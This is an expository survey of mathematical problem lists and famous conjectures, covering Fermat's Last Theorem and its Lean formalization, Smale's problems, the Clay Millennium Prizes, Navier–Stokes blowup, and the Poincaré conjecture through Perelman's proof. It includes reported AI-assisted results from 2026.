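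Fermat's Last Theorem has had few consequences, but modularity lifting became a standard tool. Taylor and colleagues used it to prove the Sato–Tate conjecture, which describes how the error terms of a typical elliptic curve are distributed. When the error term at each prime p is divided by 2√p, the limit set by Hasse's theorem, the resulting values follow a semicircular distribution, so values near 0 are the most common. In 2009, Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger also used modularity lifting to prove a far-reaching conjecture of Serre's. That conjecture leads directly from the Frey curve to the impossible form of level 2, so it gives another proof of Fermat's theorem.

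### The proof in Lean

In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a five-year project to write a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic's Claude completed a formal proof first, in 11 days in August 2026. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The proof has about 13 million lines and uses 29,511 intermediate theorems. The theorem was the last to be formalized from a list of 100 challenges that the Dutch computer scientist Freek Wiedijk had maintained for 20 years.

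Buzzard reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he checked the proof on a machine with 96 cores. The proof follows Wiles and Taylor's original argument, but works only for prime exponents of at least 17. Kummer's theorem, which applies to regular primes, covers the smaller exponents because the first irregular prime is 37. Best, Birkbeck and colleagues (2025) had already proved Kummer's theorem in Lean.

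Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. It gives a version of Fermat's theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anthropic avoided this problem by checking that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the theorem was true, and he writes that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about it from the formal proof. He was impressed, however, that AI could formalize thousands of pages of difficult mathematics in less than two weeks. He expects similar work to expose gaps in the research literature and make refereeing much easier.

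The Lean proof is less useful as a foundation for other work. Claude proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet, and Langlands and Tunnell only in the special cases needed for Fermat's theorem, and most of the code is not in a form suitable for Mathlib. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared parts of the proof with the original papers and found no mathematical error, but he found that some intermediate results apply only to Frey curves. Much work therefore remains in Buzzard's project. As of September 2026, he was still adding general definitions from number theory to Mathlib and still planned a document that would let people explore the modern proof.

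## Smale's list and the Millennium Prize Problems, 1998 to 2000

Wiles collected the Wolfskehl Prize in 1997, and within three years he had helped set up a much larger one for solving the Clay institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. Those problems and Smale's 18 were both inspired by Hilbert's list. Smale chose problems he had struggled with himself. A committee chose the institute's problems and had to state them precisely enough to decide who gets a million dollars.

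### Smale's 18 problems

In the 1990s the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold wrote to several colleagues on behalf of the International Mathematical Union, suggesting that they describe great problems for the next century. Smale's list seems to have been the only explicit reply. He first presented it in a lecture in Toronto in June 1997, at a celebration of Arnold's 60th birthday.

In *Mathematical Problems for the Next Century*, Smale (1998) gives three criteria for choosing problems. A problem should be simple to state, preferably precisely and with a yes-or-no answer. Smale should know it personally and not have found it easy. He should also believe that the question, its solution or even attempts to solve it are likely to be very important to mathematics.

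Smale's requirement that he be personally acquainted with each problem probably shaped the list most. About two-thirds of the entries concern dynamical systems or computation, where he had worked for decades. He had also seen attempts at what became his 11th problem fail. He had once set two students versions of it, and both wrote theses claiming positive answers, but one proof had a gap and the other a mistake that Smale failed to catch.

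Smale included so much computation because he expected algorithms to become an object of study in their own right. He thought the Poincaré conjecture, a question about which three-dimensional spaces are spheres, had helped manifolds (curved spaces of any dimension) become one.

### Two vague entries and two definite ones

Smale's 8th problem is to extend general equilibrium theory "to include price adjustments". The theory shows that, under certain assumptions, some set of prices makes supply equal demand in every market at once, but it does not explain how an economy reaches those prices. For a single good, one can suppose that the price rises when demand exceeds supply and falls when supply exceeds demand. With several goods, each good's price affects demand for the others. In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf described a three-good economy in which this rule makes prices circle the equilibrium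 forever.

Smale wanted a model that agrees with the existing theory and, if possible, derives price changes from the actions of individuals. He had worked on this for several years and considered it the main problem of economic theory. But many models could meet his conditions, and he gave no test for choosing between them.

Smale's 18th problem is "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" He called for a mathematical model of intelligence but added that there can be no unique one, just as physics has several models with different uses, so by his own account no single result could settle the question.

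The 14th problem is much more definite. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations:

x′ = −10x + 10y, y′ = 28x − y − xz, z′ = −(8/3)z + xy.

In computer simulations, most solutions of Lorenz's equations approach a butterfly-shaped set and move around it chaotically. But rounding errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so a computed path soon differs completely from the true one, and the simulations did not prove that the true solutions behave this way. Mathematicians had built a geometric model that they could prove was chaotic, and Smale asked whether Lorenz's equations behave like it.

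Warwick Tucker proved in a 2002 paper that they do. His program computed with ranges of values rather than single numbers and always rounded outwards, so the true solution had to lie within the computed range. Solutions can take arbitrarily long to pass near the point x = y = z = 0, so he handled that region with a separate argument.

For the 17th problem, Smale asked for an algorithm that finds an approximate solution of n polynomial equations in n unknowns, in an average time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. He and Michael Shub had already proved this for an algorithm that changed with the degrees of the equations. He wanted a single algorithm for all degrees, so anyone who took up the problem knew exactly what was missing. Carlos Beltrán and Luis Miguel Pardo found one that makes random choices. In 2017 Pierre Lairez removed the need for a separate source of randomness by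 using the later digits of the equations' coefficients. Smale had also asked "more broadly" what distinguishes tractable systems of equations from intractable ones, but people who call the 17th problem solved generally mean only the question about the algorithm.

### How the Clay institute chose seven problems

The Boston businessman Landon Clay founded the institute in 1998 with Arthur Jaffe, a Harvard mathematician. Jaffe writes in *The Millennium Grand Challenge in Mathematics* that the original plan was to collect 50 problems, pay each author $1,000 and later select at most 12. Wiles persuaded him that an open process would invite "mathematical politics", because powerful mathematicians who felt ignored might try to undermine the project. The institute's scientific board, made up of Jaffe, Wiles, Connes and the physicist Edward Witten, therefore chose the problems in private, with advice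 from trusted colleagues.

Jaffe recalls that the Riemann hypothesis and the Poincaré conjecture were on every member's first list. The board considered linking them to broader programs but generally preferred the simplest form of a question. It added P versus NP after computer scientists and logicians each called it the most important open problem in their field. Jaffe admits that a different board would have produced a different list, and that this one was not even meant to be representative.

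Jaffe originally planned a prize fund that would grow each year, so that an early solution would earn little. Then the publisher Faber & Faber offered $1 million for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture within two years, and he worried that this would overshadow the institute's announcement, so he decided to offer the full $7 million at once. This seemed safe because he did not expect many of the problems to be solved in the foreseeable future.

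The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes in Paris on 24 May 2000. Its current rules, *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), require a complete solution of the problem as officially described, so work on closely related questions does not count. The solution must normally appear in a refereed journal of worldwide repute and be generally accepted after at least two years of scrutiny. For P versus NP and Navier–Stokes, an answer in either direction can win the prize. For the other problems, a counterexample earns the full prize only if it effectively resolves the question. If the problem remains open after a small change in wording, the counterexample may earn a much smaller award, so nobody can win the million dollars by exploiting an error in the statement.

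The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledges that the prize rules were written when formal verification of proofs by computer was far less developed. It still defends the slow process, arguing that a solution needs the broad acceptance that comes from understanding as well as correctness.

In the institute's book, *The Millennium Prize Problems*, Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles distinguish its purpose from Hilbert's, writing that the aim was "not to define new challenges" but to record some of the hardest existing ones. All seven problems were indeed already well known. The contrast in purpose is less convincing, because they also wanted to emphasize the importance of working on the deepest problems. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) even describes the problems as "foci for the continuing struggle" to understand mathematics,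 which is close to what Hilbert wanted.

The lists differ more clearly in precision and breadth. One or two specialists wrote the official statement of each Clay problem. All but two of Smale's entries are fairly definite questions, compared with about half of Hilbert's. The Clay list is the shortest, but it covers number theory, geometry, topology, analysis, computer science and physics, while Smale stayed close to his own research. A committee that has to agree will tend to choose problems whose importance nobody disputes, so the Clay board would have been unlikely to accept Smale's question about intelligence.

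### Four ways to solve the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes under its own motion, pressure, friction and outside forces. The open question was whether a smooth flow can blow up, meaning that its velocity grows without limit in a finite time. The simpler equation y′ = y² − y shows how this might happen. Here y² drives growth, while −y acts like friction. A solution that starts at 1/2 decays toward zero, but one that starts at 2 becomes infinite after about 0.69 units of time.

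Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, gives the official statement. To allow solvers "reasonable leeway", he accepts a proof of any one of four claims:

| | In all of space | In a flow that repeats periodically in space |
|---|---|---|
| With no outside force, every smooth starting velocity leads to a flow that stays smooth forever | A | B |
| For some smooth starting velocity and some smooth force, no such flow exists | C | D |

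A and C could both be true, because a fluid might blow up only when a force acts on it. If A is false, a fluid can blow up with no force acting on it, and C is true because the force in C may be zero. A proof of either A or C would qualify for the prize.

The solution that OpenAI announced in September 2026, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, proves C and D for a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force. The construction needs this force right up to the blowup. If the force could be switched off just before then, the velocity at that moment would be a starting velocity that leads to blowup without any force, which would disprove A. The proof therefore answers the official question but does not show that a fluid can blow up without a force. It also does not settle Smale's 15th problem, which has no force term.

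The periodic version originally had a loophole because Fefferman required the velocity to repeat in space but not the pressure. Tao (2011) showed in *Localisation and Compactness Properties of the Navier-Stokes Global Regularity Problem* that the force could therefore be eliminated by adding an accelerating drift to the whole flow. Under that wording, D was true exactly when B was false, so allowing a force gave solvers no extra leeway. An erratum now requires the pressure to repeat as well.

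Jaffe had planned for the board to compare the seven official statements for consistency, but the discussion never took place. The board might have asked then whether a blowup caused by a force should count. Fefferman had openly listed the alternatives decades earlier, so it would be unfair to call the result problem substitution. But someone who hears only that the Navier–Stokes problem has been solved could easily draw the wrong conclusion about fluids.

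### Perelman's refusal

Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. The institute awarded him the prize in 2010, but he turned it down, as he had the Fields Medal in 2006. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that he objected to Richard Hamilton's exclusion from the Millennium Prize because he considered Hamilton's work important to his own. He told the Russian news agency Interfax that the mathematical community's decisions were unjust and that Hamilton had contributed no less than he had.

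The current rules would allow a different decision. The institute can include a mathematician in an award if the solution depends crucially on their earlier work. It can also relax the publication requirements when experts think a proof is probably correct. But someone still has to decide which earlier contributions were crucial, and when many people have worked on a problem for a century, any short list of winners will leave some of them out.

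### Do prizes and lists redirect research?

Five years after the announcement, Jaffe wrote that the challenge had a "profound impact" on research mathematicians. He mentioned papers, courses and conferences but did not count them, and he conceded that cause and effect are hard to quantify. He also reported that in less than a year the institute received more than 600 letters, emails and manuscripts from people claiming solutions. The Wolfskehl Prize had attracted about as many failed proofs in its first year. Large prizes evidently attract amateurs, but it is much less clear whether they influence professionals.

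Older evidence suggests that they can. In the 18th century, academies in Paris, Berlin and St Petersburg regularly set prize questions with deadlines, and Leonhard Euler won twelve of these prizes. Gray's essay in the book by Carlson and colleagues describes a Berlin competition on the laws governing winds, which drew eleven entries. Jean d'Alembert won it in 1746 with the first general use of partial differential equations in physics. The Navier–Stokes equations are also partial differential equations. But the academies chose topics that leading scholars already cared about, so some of this work might have happened anyway.

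Three statistical studies bear on the question:

- Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, examined prizes that an English agricultural society offered for new technology between 1839 and 1939. The society rotated some prize categories on a fixed schedule, so it was not simply choosing fields that were already growing. The prizes increased the number of competitors and the quality of patents, and medals mattered more than money.
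- Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, compared topics whose researchers had won prizes with similar topics whose researchers had not. In the five to ten years after a prize, the prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers and attracted 37% more newcomers.
- George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2015), in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared Fields medallists with other outstanding mathematicians. Both groups published at similar rates before the award, but the winners published less afterwards, partly because they moved into unfamiliar topics.

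The study of agricultural prizes is the most relevant because those prizes, like the Millennium Prizes, were announced in advance. The 2021 study's findings may just reflect prize committees recognizing promising topics early, although the researchers tried to allow for this by matching. None of the three studies examined whether mathematicians moved towards the seven Millennium problems after May 2000. One could test this by comparing how many papers appeared on those problems and on equally famous ones that the board left out, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

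The prize money has probably mattered little to those who succeeded. Perelman began his work before the prize existed, and Daily Baltic reports that OpenAI will not seek the prize for Navier–Stokes. The list's fame may still have influenced which problems AI companies chose.

### Erdős's small rewards and DARPA's grants

Erdős constantly posed problems in papers, lectures and letters, and offered cash for hundreds of them. He set the prizes, from about $10 to $10,000, roughly according to how hard he thought each problem was. Szemerédi received $1,000 for his theorem on evenly spaced numbers. Many winners framed their cheques instead of cashing them, which suggests they valued the recognition more than the money.

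Most of Erdős's problems are well defined, and they vary enormously in difficulty. A student might solve one in a few weeks, whereas someone who chooses a Millennium problem may have no results after ten years. Mathematicians can therefore learn much sooner whether a new method is useful by trying it on his collection than by trying it on a short list of famous problems. But a solution to a small problem may not lead to anything further, and Erdős rarely explained what larger theory he hoped for.

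The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) took almost the opposite approach in 2007. It published 23 "mathematical challenges", the same number as Hilbert, and invited researchers to apply for funding. Three are specific conjectures to settle, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Hodge conjecture. Most are much broader, such as developing a mathematical theory of the brain or answering the question "What are the fundamental laws of biology?"

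Vague wording is less of a problem for a funder that pays in advance, as DARPA does, because reviewers only have to decide whether a proposal is promising. The Clay institute pays only for finished solutions, so it has to say what counts as one. But DARPA's approach makes success hard to recognize. Nearly two decades later, it is still unclear what would count as finding the fundamental laws of biology.

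### Status in December 2026

The table combines both lists. "Open" means that no complete solution was widely known in early December 2026. AI systems have been solving problems so quickly that some less famous entries may already be out of date. The Poincaré conjecture is the only problem for which the Clay institute has awarded a prize (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*).

| Problem | Smale's number | On Clay's list | Status |
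|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1 | Yes | AI-assisted proof, November 2026 |
| Poincaré conjecture | 2 | Yes | Perelman's proof, 2002–2003 |
| P versus NP | 3 | Yes | Open |
| Number of integer zeros of a polynomial | 4 | No | Open |
| Time needed to decide Diophantine equations in two unknowns | 5 | No | Open |
| Whether n orbiting bodies have finitely many rigidly rotating arrangements | 6 | No | Solved for four bodies; partial results for five |
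| Spreading points over a sphere | 7 | No | Open |
| Price dynamics | 8 | No | Too vague to settle |
| Fast exact algorithm for linear inequalities | 9 | No | Open |
| Closing lemma (turning nearly repeating motion into repeating motion) | 10 | No | Solved in some cases |
| Whether one-dimensional dynamics is generally hyperbolic (a form of stability) | 11 | No | Solved for real maps, open for complex ones |
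| Transformations that commute only with their own repetitions | 12 | No | Solved in some cases |
| Number of limit cycles (part of Hilbert's 16th) | 13 | No | Open |
| Lorenz attractor | 14 | No | Tucker's proof, 2002 |
| Navier–Stokes equations | 15 | Yes | AI proof of Clay's version, September 2026; it does not settle Smale's |
| Jacobian conjecture (on when polynomial maps can be reversed) | 16 | No | AI solution, 2026 |
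| Solving polynomial systems | 17 | No | Precise question solved by 2017 |
| Limits of intelligence | 18 | No | Too vague to settle |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | – | Yes | Open |
| Hodge conjecture | – | Yes | Open |
| Yang–Mills theory and the mass gap | – | Yes | No complete solution |

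## The Poincaré conjecture and Thurston's geometrization program, 1904 to 2026

Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture as one case of a much broader statement about three-dimensional spaces. The American mathematician William Thurston had proposed that statement about 20 years earlier, hoping it would guide research better than Poincaré's question had.

### Loops that shrink

Any loop on the surface of a ball can shrink to a point without leaving the surface, but a loop that passes through the hole of a doughnut cannot. The sphere is the only finite surface without an edge on which every loop can shrink to a point.

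Poincaré asked whether the same is true one dimension higher. A 3-manifold is a space that looks like ordinary space near every point, and it is closed if it is finite in extent and has no boundary. One example is a room where anyone who leaves through a wall, the floor or the ceiling comes back in from the opposite side. A string running from one wall to the opposite one is then a loop that cannot shrink to a point. Another example is the 3-sphere, which consists of all points at distance 1 from a centre in four-dimensional space. Gluing the surfaces of two solid balls together point by point also produces a 3-sphere. Every loop in it can shrink to a point. The Poincaré conjecture is that any closed 3-manifold with this property is the same as the 3-sphere, meaning that the points of the two spaces can be matched one to one, continuously in both directions.

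Poincaré had first hoped that a weaker test would identify the 3-sphere, namely whether every loop is the edge of some surface in the space, not necessarily a disc. In 1904 he found a counterexample. In modern terms, one builds it from a solid dodecahedron, which has twelve five-sided faces, by gluing each face to the opposite one after a tenth of a turn. This space passes the weaker test, but some of its loops cannot be shrunk to a point. Poincaré then asked whether shrinking loops would identify the 3-sphere, but he did not pursue the question. Thurston recalls in *Three dimensional manifolds, Kleinian groups and hyperbolic geometry* (1982) that Poincaré thought it would take him too far afield.

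Attempts to prove the conjecture directly failed for decades. Dehn, who had solved Hilbert's third problem, published a basic lemma about surfaces in 3-manifolds in 1910. Its proof had a serious gap, which Christos Papakyriakopoulos closed only in 1957 (Martelli, 2026, *Geometrisation of 3-manifolds*). In 1934 the British mathematician J. H. C. Whitehead published a proof of the conjecture. His proof relied on the assumption that an infinite 3-manifold that can shrink to a point within itself must be topologically the same as ordinary three-dimensional space, but he soon constructed a counterexample.

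### Five dimensions and more, then four

In higher dimensions, shrinking loops are not enough to identify a sphere, so the generalized conjecture requires that in an n-dimensional space, spheres of every dimension below n can shrink too. Smale proved it in 1961 for every n from 5 upwards.

Smale built the space from simple pieces called handles and cancelled them in pairs until only two balls remained, glued along their boundaries. To cancel a pair, he often had to slide parts of the space past each other, guided by a two-dimensional disc that must not cross itself. Two sheets of a surface in n dimensions typically meet in a set of dimension 2 + 2 − n. For n = 5 this is negative, so a small push separates them. Manolescu (2023), in *Khovanov homology and four-dimensional topology*, calls this having "enough room". In four dimensions the sheets typically meet at isolated points, and in three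 dimensions they meet along curves. No small push can remove these intersections.

Michael Freedman dealt with the isolated points in 1982. When a disc crossed itself, he added more discs to undo the crossings, then more to undo theirs, and so on forever. He proved that the infinite tower is topologically the same as an ordinary handle. This settled the four-dimensional conjecture for continuous matchings, but his construction does not produce smooth ones. It also gave no way to deal with the curves that appear in three dimensions.

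### Thurston's broader conjecture

Every closed surface with two sides has a geometry that is the same at every point. The sphere has a round geometry, and the doughnut has a flat one, which comes from gluing together the opposite sides of a rectangle. Surfaces with more holes have hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°.

Three-dimensional spaces are much more complicated than surfaces, and Thurston thought that until shortly before his paper there had been little reason to expect anything similar for them. His geometrization conjecture is that every closed 3-manifold can be cut in a standard way into pieces that each have one of eight geometries. The first cuts are along spheres that do not enclose a ball, and balls then fill the holes they leave. The remaining cuts are along tori, which are doughnut-shaped surfaces.

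Poincaré's dodecahedron shows how a space can determine its own geometry. After the gluing, its edges meet in threes, so each angle between neighbouring faces must be 120°. In ordinary space the angle is about 116.6°, which leaves a gap. But in the 3-sphere a regular dodecahedron's angles increase with its size, and at the right size they are 120°. If the faces are glued with three-tenths of a full turn instead of one-tenth, the edges meet in fives and the angles must be 72°. In hyperbolic space the angles decrease as the dodecahedron grows, and at the right size they are 72°.

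The remaining six geometries are ordinary Euclidean geometry and five in which some directions differ from others, such as the geometry of a sphere combined with a line. Thurston considered hyperbolic geometry by far the most interesting of the eight and wrote that the other seven occur only in exceptional cases.

The Poincaré conjecture follows quickly from the geometrization conjecture. A closed piece with a geometry is one of eight model spaces folded up by a group of symmetries, as the room with matching walls is ordinary space folded up by translations. Each symmetry other than the identity gives a loop that cannot shrink to a point. If every loop in a closed 3-manifold can shrink, there are no tori to cut along, because each would contain a loop that cannot. Each piece left after cutting along spheres must be an unfolded model space, and the 3-sphere is the only finite one. Joining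 3-spheres together gives another 3-sphere, so the original manifold is a 3-sphere.

Thurston proved his conjecture for Haken manifolds, which contain a suitable surface to start cutting along. This result covers the space around any knot. Such a space is hyperbolic unless the knot can lie on a doughnut's surface or winds around inside a thickened copy of another knot. Robert Riley had predicted this from computer calculations, which Thurston said gave him a big impetus to find a proof. When Thurston first heard the suggestion that all Haken manifolds might have geometric structures, he immediately thought of "obvious" counterexamples, made by thickening a surface and gluing its two sides together after a complicated transformation, but these turned out to be hyperbolic.

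### The 24 questions

Thurston's paper ends with 24 questions and projects, the first of which is the geometrization conjecture. Thirteen are yes-or-no questions, and most of the others are projects, such as writing a computer program to find hyperbolic structures. Several are far too vague to meet the Clay institute's standards, but Thurston often explained how the entries were related. For example, he thought that the 6th, 7th and 8th would together settle the 5th, and that the 4th might lead to the 1st. Hilbert explained such connections much less, so a reader who solved one of his problems could not easily tell how it would help with the others.

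Thurston hoped that mathematicians might have a solid understanding of the subject by 2000, but it took slightly longer. Series (2005) reports that in the previous five years mathematicians had settled three major conjectures about the groups associated with hyperbolic spaces, all closely related to Thurston's questions. According to *3-manifold groups* (2012), the questions guided research on hyperbolic 3-manifolds, and mathematicians had answered all but five by early 2012. One of those five, the 23rd, asks for a proof that the volumes of hyperbolic 3-manifolds are not all rational multiples of one another.

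In his 16th question, Thurston asked whether every hyperbolic 3-manifold has a finite cover that is Haken. A finite cover of a space is a larger space that wraps around it a fixed number of times, as a circle can wrap around another circle. A positive answer would have helped with geometrization, but Thurston saw little prospect of finding such covers without first knowing that the space was hyperbolic. In 2012 Ian Agol proved that the covers exist, using the hyperbolic structure and work by Daniel Wise, Jeremy Kahn and Vladimir Markovic. He also answered the 18th question, whether some finite cover always comes from thickening and gluing a surface as in Thurston's supposed counterexamples. Thurston had called that question "dubious-sounding" but thought the answer might be yes.

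The program also influenced work outside the study of 3-manifolds. In *Future Directions in 3-Manifold Geometry and Topology*, Agol lists geometric group theory, which studies groups by treating them as shapes, among the fields the program strongly influenced.

### Ricci flow and Perelman's proof

Richard Hamilton introduced the method that eventually worked in 1982, the year Thurston's paper appeared. He started with any way of measuring distances on the space, written g, and let it change according to the equation

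∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g).

Here Ric is the Ricci curvature, a kind of average curvature in each direction. Distances shrink in directions where it is positive and grow where it is negative. The flow tends to even out differences in curvature, much as heat spreads through a metal bar. A round 3-sphere of initial radius r₀ stays round as it shrinks. Its radius r at time t satisfies r² = r₀² − 4t, so it vanishes at time r₀²/4.

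Hamilton proved that if a space starts with positive Ricci curvature everywhere, Ricci flow makes it rounder as it shrinks. Such a space must be a 3-sphere if every loop in it can be shrunk to a point. But nobody knew how to give an arbitrary space positive Ricci curvature, and without it the flow can break down before the shape becomes simple.

Suppose that two large, roughly round regions of radius 10 are joined by a thin neck whose cross-sections are ordinary spheres of radius 1. The neck's radius r approximately satisfies r² = 1 − 2t, so the neck pinches off around time 1/2, while a round 3-sphere of radius 10 would last until time 25. Hamilton proposed to stop the flow just before the neck pinches off, cut through it, close both ends with caps and restart the flow. This procedure, called surgery, performs one of Thurston's cuts along spheres. But Hamilton could not show that every singularity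 has a neck to cut. In particular, he could not exclude a singularity shaped like the product of a line and a cigar, a long thin tube closed at one end.

Perelman excluded the cigar in the first of his three papers, posted in November 2002. He defined a quantity called entropy, which depends on the geometry and a chosen scale and never decreases as the flow runs, provided the scale shrinks at the matching rate. If a region became very thin relative to its curvature, the entropy would be far below its starting value, which is impossible. More precisely, in any finite period there is a constant κ > 0 such that every ball of radius r whose curvature stays below about 1/r² has volume at least κr³. The product of the cigar and a line violates this bound. Far from the cigar's tip, the product is almost flat, so large balls there meet the curvature condition. But because the tube has a fixed width,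 their volume is proportional only to r², which is less than κr³ for large r.

Perelman could then show that the high-curvature regions where singularities form always look like a neck, a neck with a cap, or an entire closed space of positive curvature. In the second paper, he used this to show that surgery is always possible and that only finitely many surgeries occur in any finite time. In the third paper, which is seven pages long, he proved that if every loop in the original space can be shrunk to a point, the whole space disappears in finite time. The pieces that vanish must then be 3-spheres. Undoing the surgeries joins these 3-spheres together, so the original space is a 3-sphere.

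In other spaces the flow may continue forever. Perelman showed that the parts that stay thick become hyperbolic and that tori separate them from the thin parts. Mathematicians already knew how to divide the thin parts into geometric pieces, so this proved the geometrization conjecture. Several teams checked the details over the next few years and found no serious gap.

### Did the broader conjecture make the narrow one easier?

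Thurston expected his conjecture to be more productive than Poincaré's because it applies to all 3-manifolds, so people could test it on as many examples as they liked. He used a computer to find hyperbolic structures on families of spaces, then proved by hand that the exceptions had other geometries. Poincaré's conjecture offered no comparable way to make partial progress, because anyone working only on it had one confirmed example, the 3-sphere, and had to reason about hypothetical spaces that turned out not to exist.

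Thurston's theorem about Haken manifolds did not apply directly to Poincaré's case, because a closed space in which every loop shrinks contains no surface of the kind the theorem requires. In 1982 he thought the most promising approach was to study the effect of removing a thickened knot from a space and gluing it back differently. By 1994 he doubted, correctly, that the general proof would consist of "pushing the same proof further". Hamilton had found Ricci flow by a different route, inspired by earlier geometric work on equations that resemble the heat equation.

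In Perelman's account, the broader conjecture, geometrization, played a larger role. He presented his first paper as part of Hamilton's program for proving geometrization and ended it with a sketch of such a proof. The mathematics also supports this view, because the flow, the entropy and the surgery work for every closed 3-manifold, and the assumption that every loop can be shrunk to a point is used only at the end. Geometrization also described what the flow should produce, which gave mathematicians good reason to keep studying singularities that they might have treated as failures if they had been working only on the Poincaré conjecture. It probably did more to set the aim and give people confidence than to shape the method. The Poincaré conjecture was still easier to prove in one respect, because Perelman's third paper made it unnecessary to study the flow's behavior over infinite time.

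### Foliations and the notes for 1,200 people

Thurston also thought that a mathematician can damage a field by solving its problems too quickly. His first subject was foliations, ways of filling a space with layers like the sheets in plywood. In the 1970s he proved several major theorems about them, including one that determines which spaces have a foliation. He recalled that within a couple of years people were advising each other not to enter the field because he was "cleaning it out". Graduate students stopped choosing it, although he believed many interesting and approachable questions remained.

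He blamed this partly on his papers, which were very hard to learn from because they assumed background knowledge that few people had. He also blamed his own assumption that mathematicians wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and get credit for their own theorems.

Thurston worked differently on 3-manifolds, where hardly any topologists knew enough hyperbolic geometry to follow him. He mailed course notes to about 1,200 people, explained the ideas at workshops, and concentrated on definitions and ways of thinking. He was slow to publish everything he could prove, which left room for others to publish theorems and find different proofs. By his own account he lost some credit this way, but many more people came to understand the subject.

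This account warrants some caution because, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, Thurston was defending himself against Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had complained in 1993 that he never fully published his proof for Haken manifolds. They saw what he describes as leaving room for others as a failure to finish the work. Seminar groups told him they had needed three weeks to work out a single section of his notes. The comparison with foliations also covers only two fields, and hyperbolic 3-manifolds may simply have been a richer subject. Still, many people answered the 24 questions over the following three decades, as one would expect if he had succeeded in bringing others into the subject.

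### The smooth conjecture in four dimensions

Freedman's theorem left open whether a smooth four-dimensional space that matches the 4-sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. A smooth matching must have derivatives of every order in both directions. The function y = x³ matches the number line with itself continuously, but its inverse, the cube root, has no finite derivative at 0. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that this shows only that one matching fails, since y = x matches the line with itself smoothly. Disproving the smooth conjecture requires showing that some space matches the 4-sphere continuously but has no smooth matching with it.

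Any two 3-manifolds that match continuously also match smoothly, so Perelman settled both versions of the conjecture in three dimensions. In seven dimensions the smooth version is false, because John Milnor found "exotic" spheres in 1956 that match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. For decades topologists had possible examples in four dimensions but no invariant (a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly) that could distinguish them from the 4-sphere. When they began to test candidates with an invariant derived from Khovanov homology, a theory developed for knots, Selman Akbulut proved within days that the main family they had planned to test consisted entirely of ordinary 4-spheres. In 2023 Manolescu described a strategy based on Khovanov homology as not yet successful.

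An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December 2026. The lead paper uses an invariant derived from Khovanov homology to distinguish exotic spheres from the ordinary one. The Lean proof instead counts solutions of the monopole equations, which originated in physics, and its final theorem is the negation of the conjecture. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) compared the theorem's statement with the standard one and found that it expresses the intended claim, that some smooth four-dimensional space has the same basic shape as the 4-sphere but does not match it smoothly.

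Poincaré asked whether a closed three-dimensional manifold in which every loop can be shrunk to a point must be topologically a 3-sphere, and the answer is yes. The new exotic spheres do not affect Freedman's theorem, the four-dimensional counterpart, either, because they are topologically ordinary 4-spheres.

Four-dimensional topology has no program like geometrization to guide further work. Andrei Markov proved in 1958 that no algorithm can decide whether two closed four-dimensional spaces are topologically the same, so a usable classification of all of them is out of reach. Mathematicians can still ask how many smooth versions the 4-sphere has. OpenAI's companion papers show that there are infinitely many, but the Lean proof does not cover this result.

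## The sixth problem and axioms for physics, 1900 to 2025

Hilbert's sixth problem, unlike Thurston's program, did not begin with a conjecture that somebody could prove. Mathematicians made progress by finding definite questions within it, one of which led to a major result by Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma in 2024 and 2025.

### Two requests

Hilbert proposed to treat "by means of axioms, those physical sciences in which mathematics plays an important part", above all probability and mechanics. His model was his 1899 book, which derived Euclid's geometry from an explicit list of axioms.

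More specifically, Hilbert wanted mathematicians to make rigorous the limiting processes that the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann had sketched, which lead "from the atomistic view to the laws of motion of continua". A continuum is matter that fills space without gaps, as water appears to.

Many historians dismissed the sixth problem as a slip or an artificial addition to the list. Corry argues in *Hilbert's 6th Problem* that it was the only entry that occupied Hilbert continually, from at least 1894 to 1932. A few months before the Paris lecture, Hilbert met Boltzmann in Munich. Boltzmann said in a talk there that he would not be so rash as to lift the veil that conceals the future. Hilbert opened the Paris lecture by asking who would not be glad to lift that veil.

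Hilbert mainly wanted axioms for examining theories that already worked. In December 1899 he complained to the philosopher Gottlob Frege that physicists kept adding assumptions without checking them against earlier ones and so let "sheer nonsense" into their research. But he did not think physicists should wait for secure foundations. In 1905 he compared science to a building in which people rightly set up comfortable rooms first and strengthen the foundations when they show signs of giving way. Corry concludes that the sixth problem is really a general task, for which Hilbert set no clear criteria of success.

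### Axioms for separate theories

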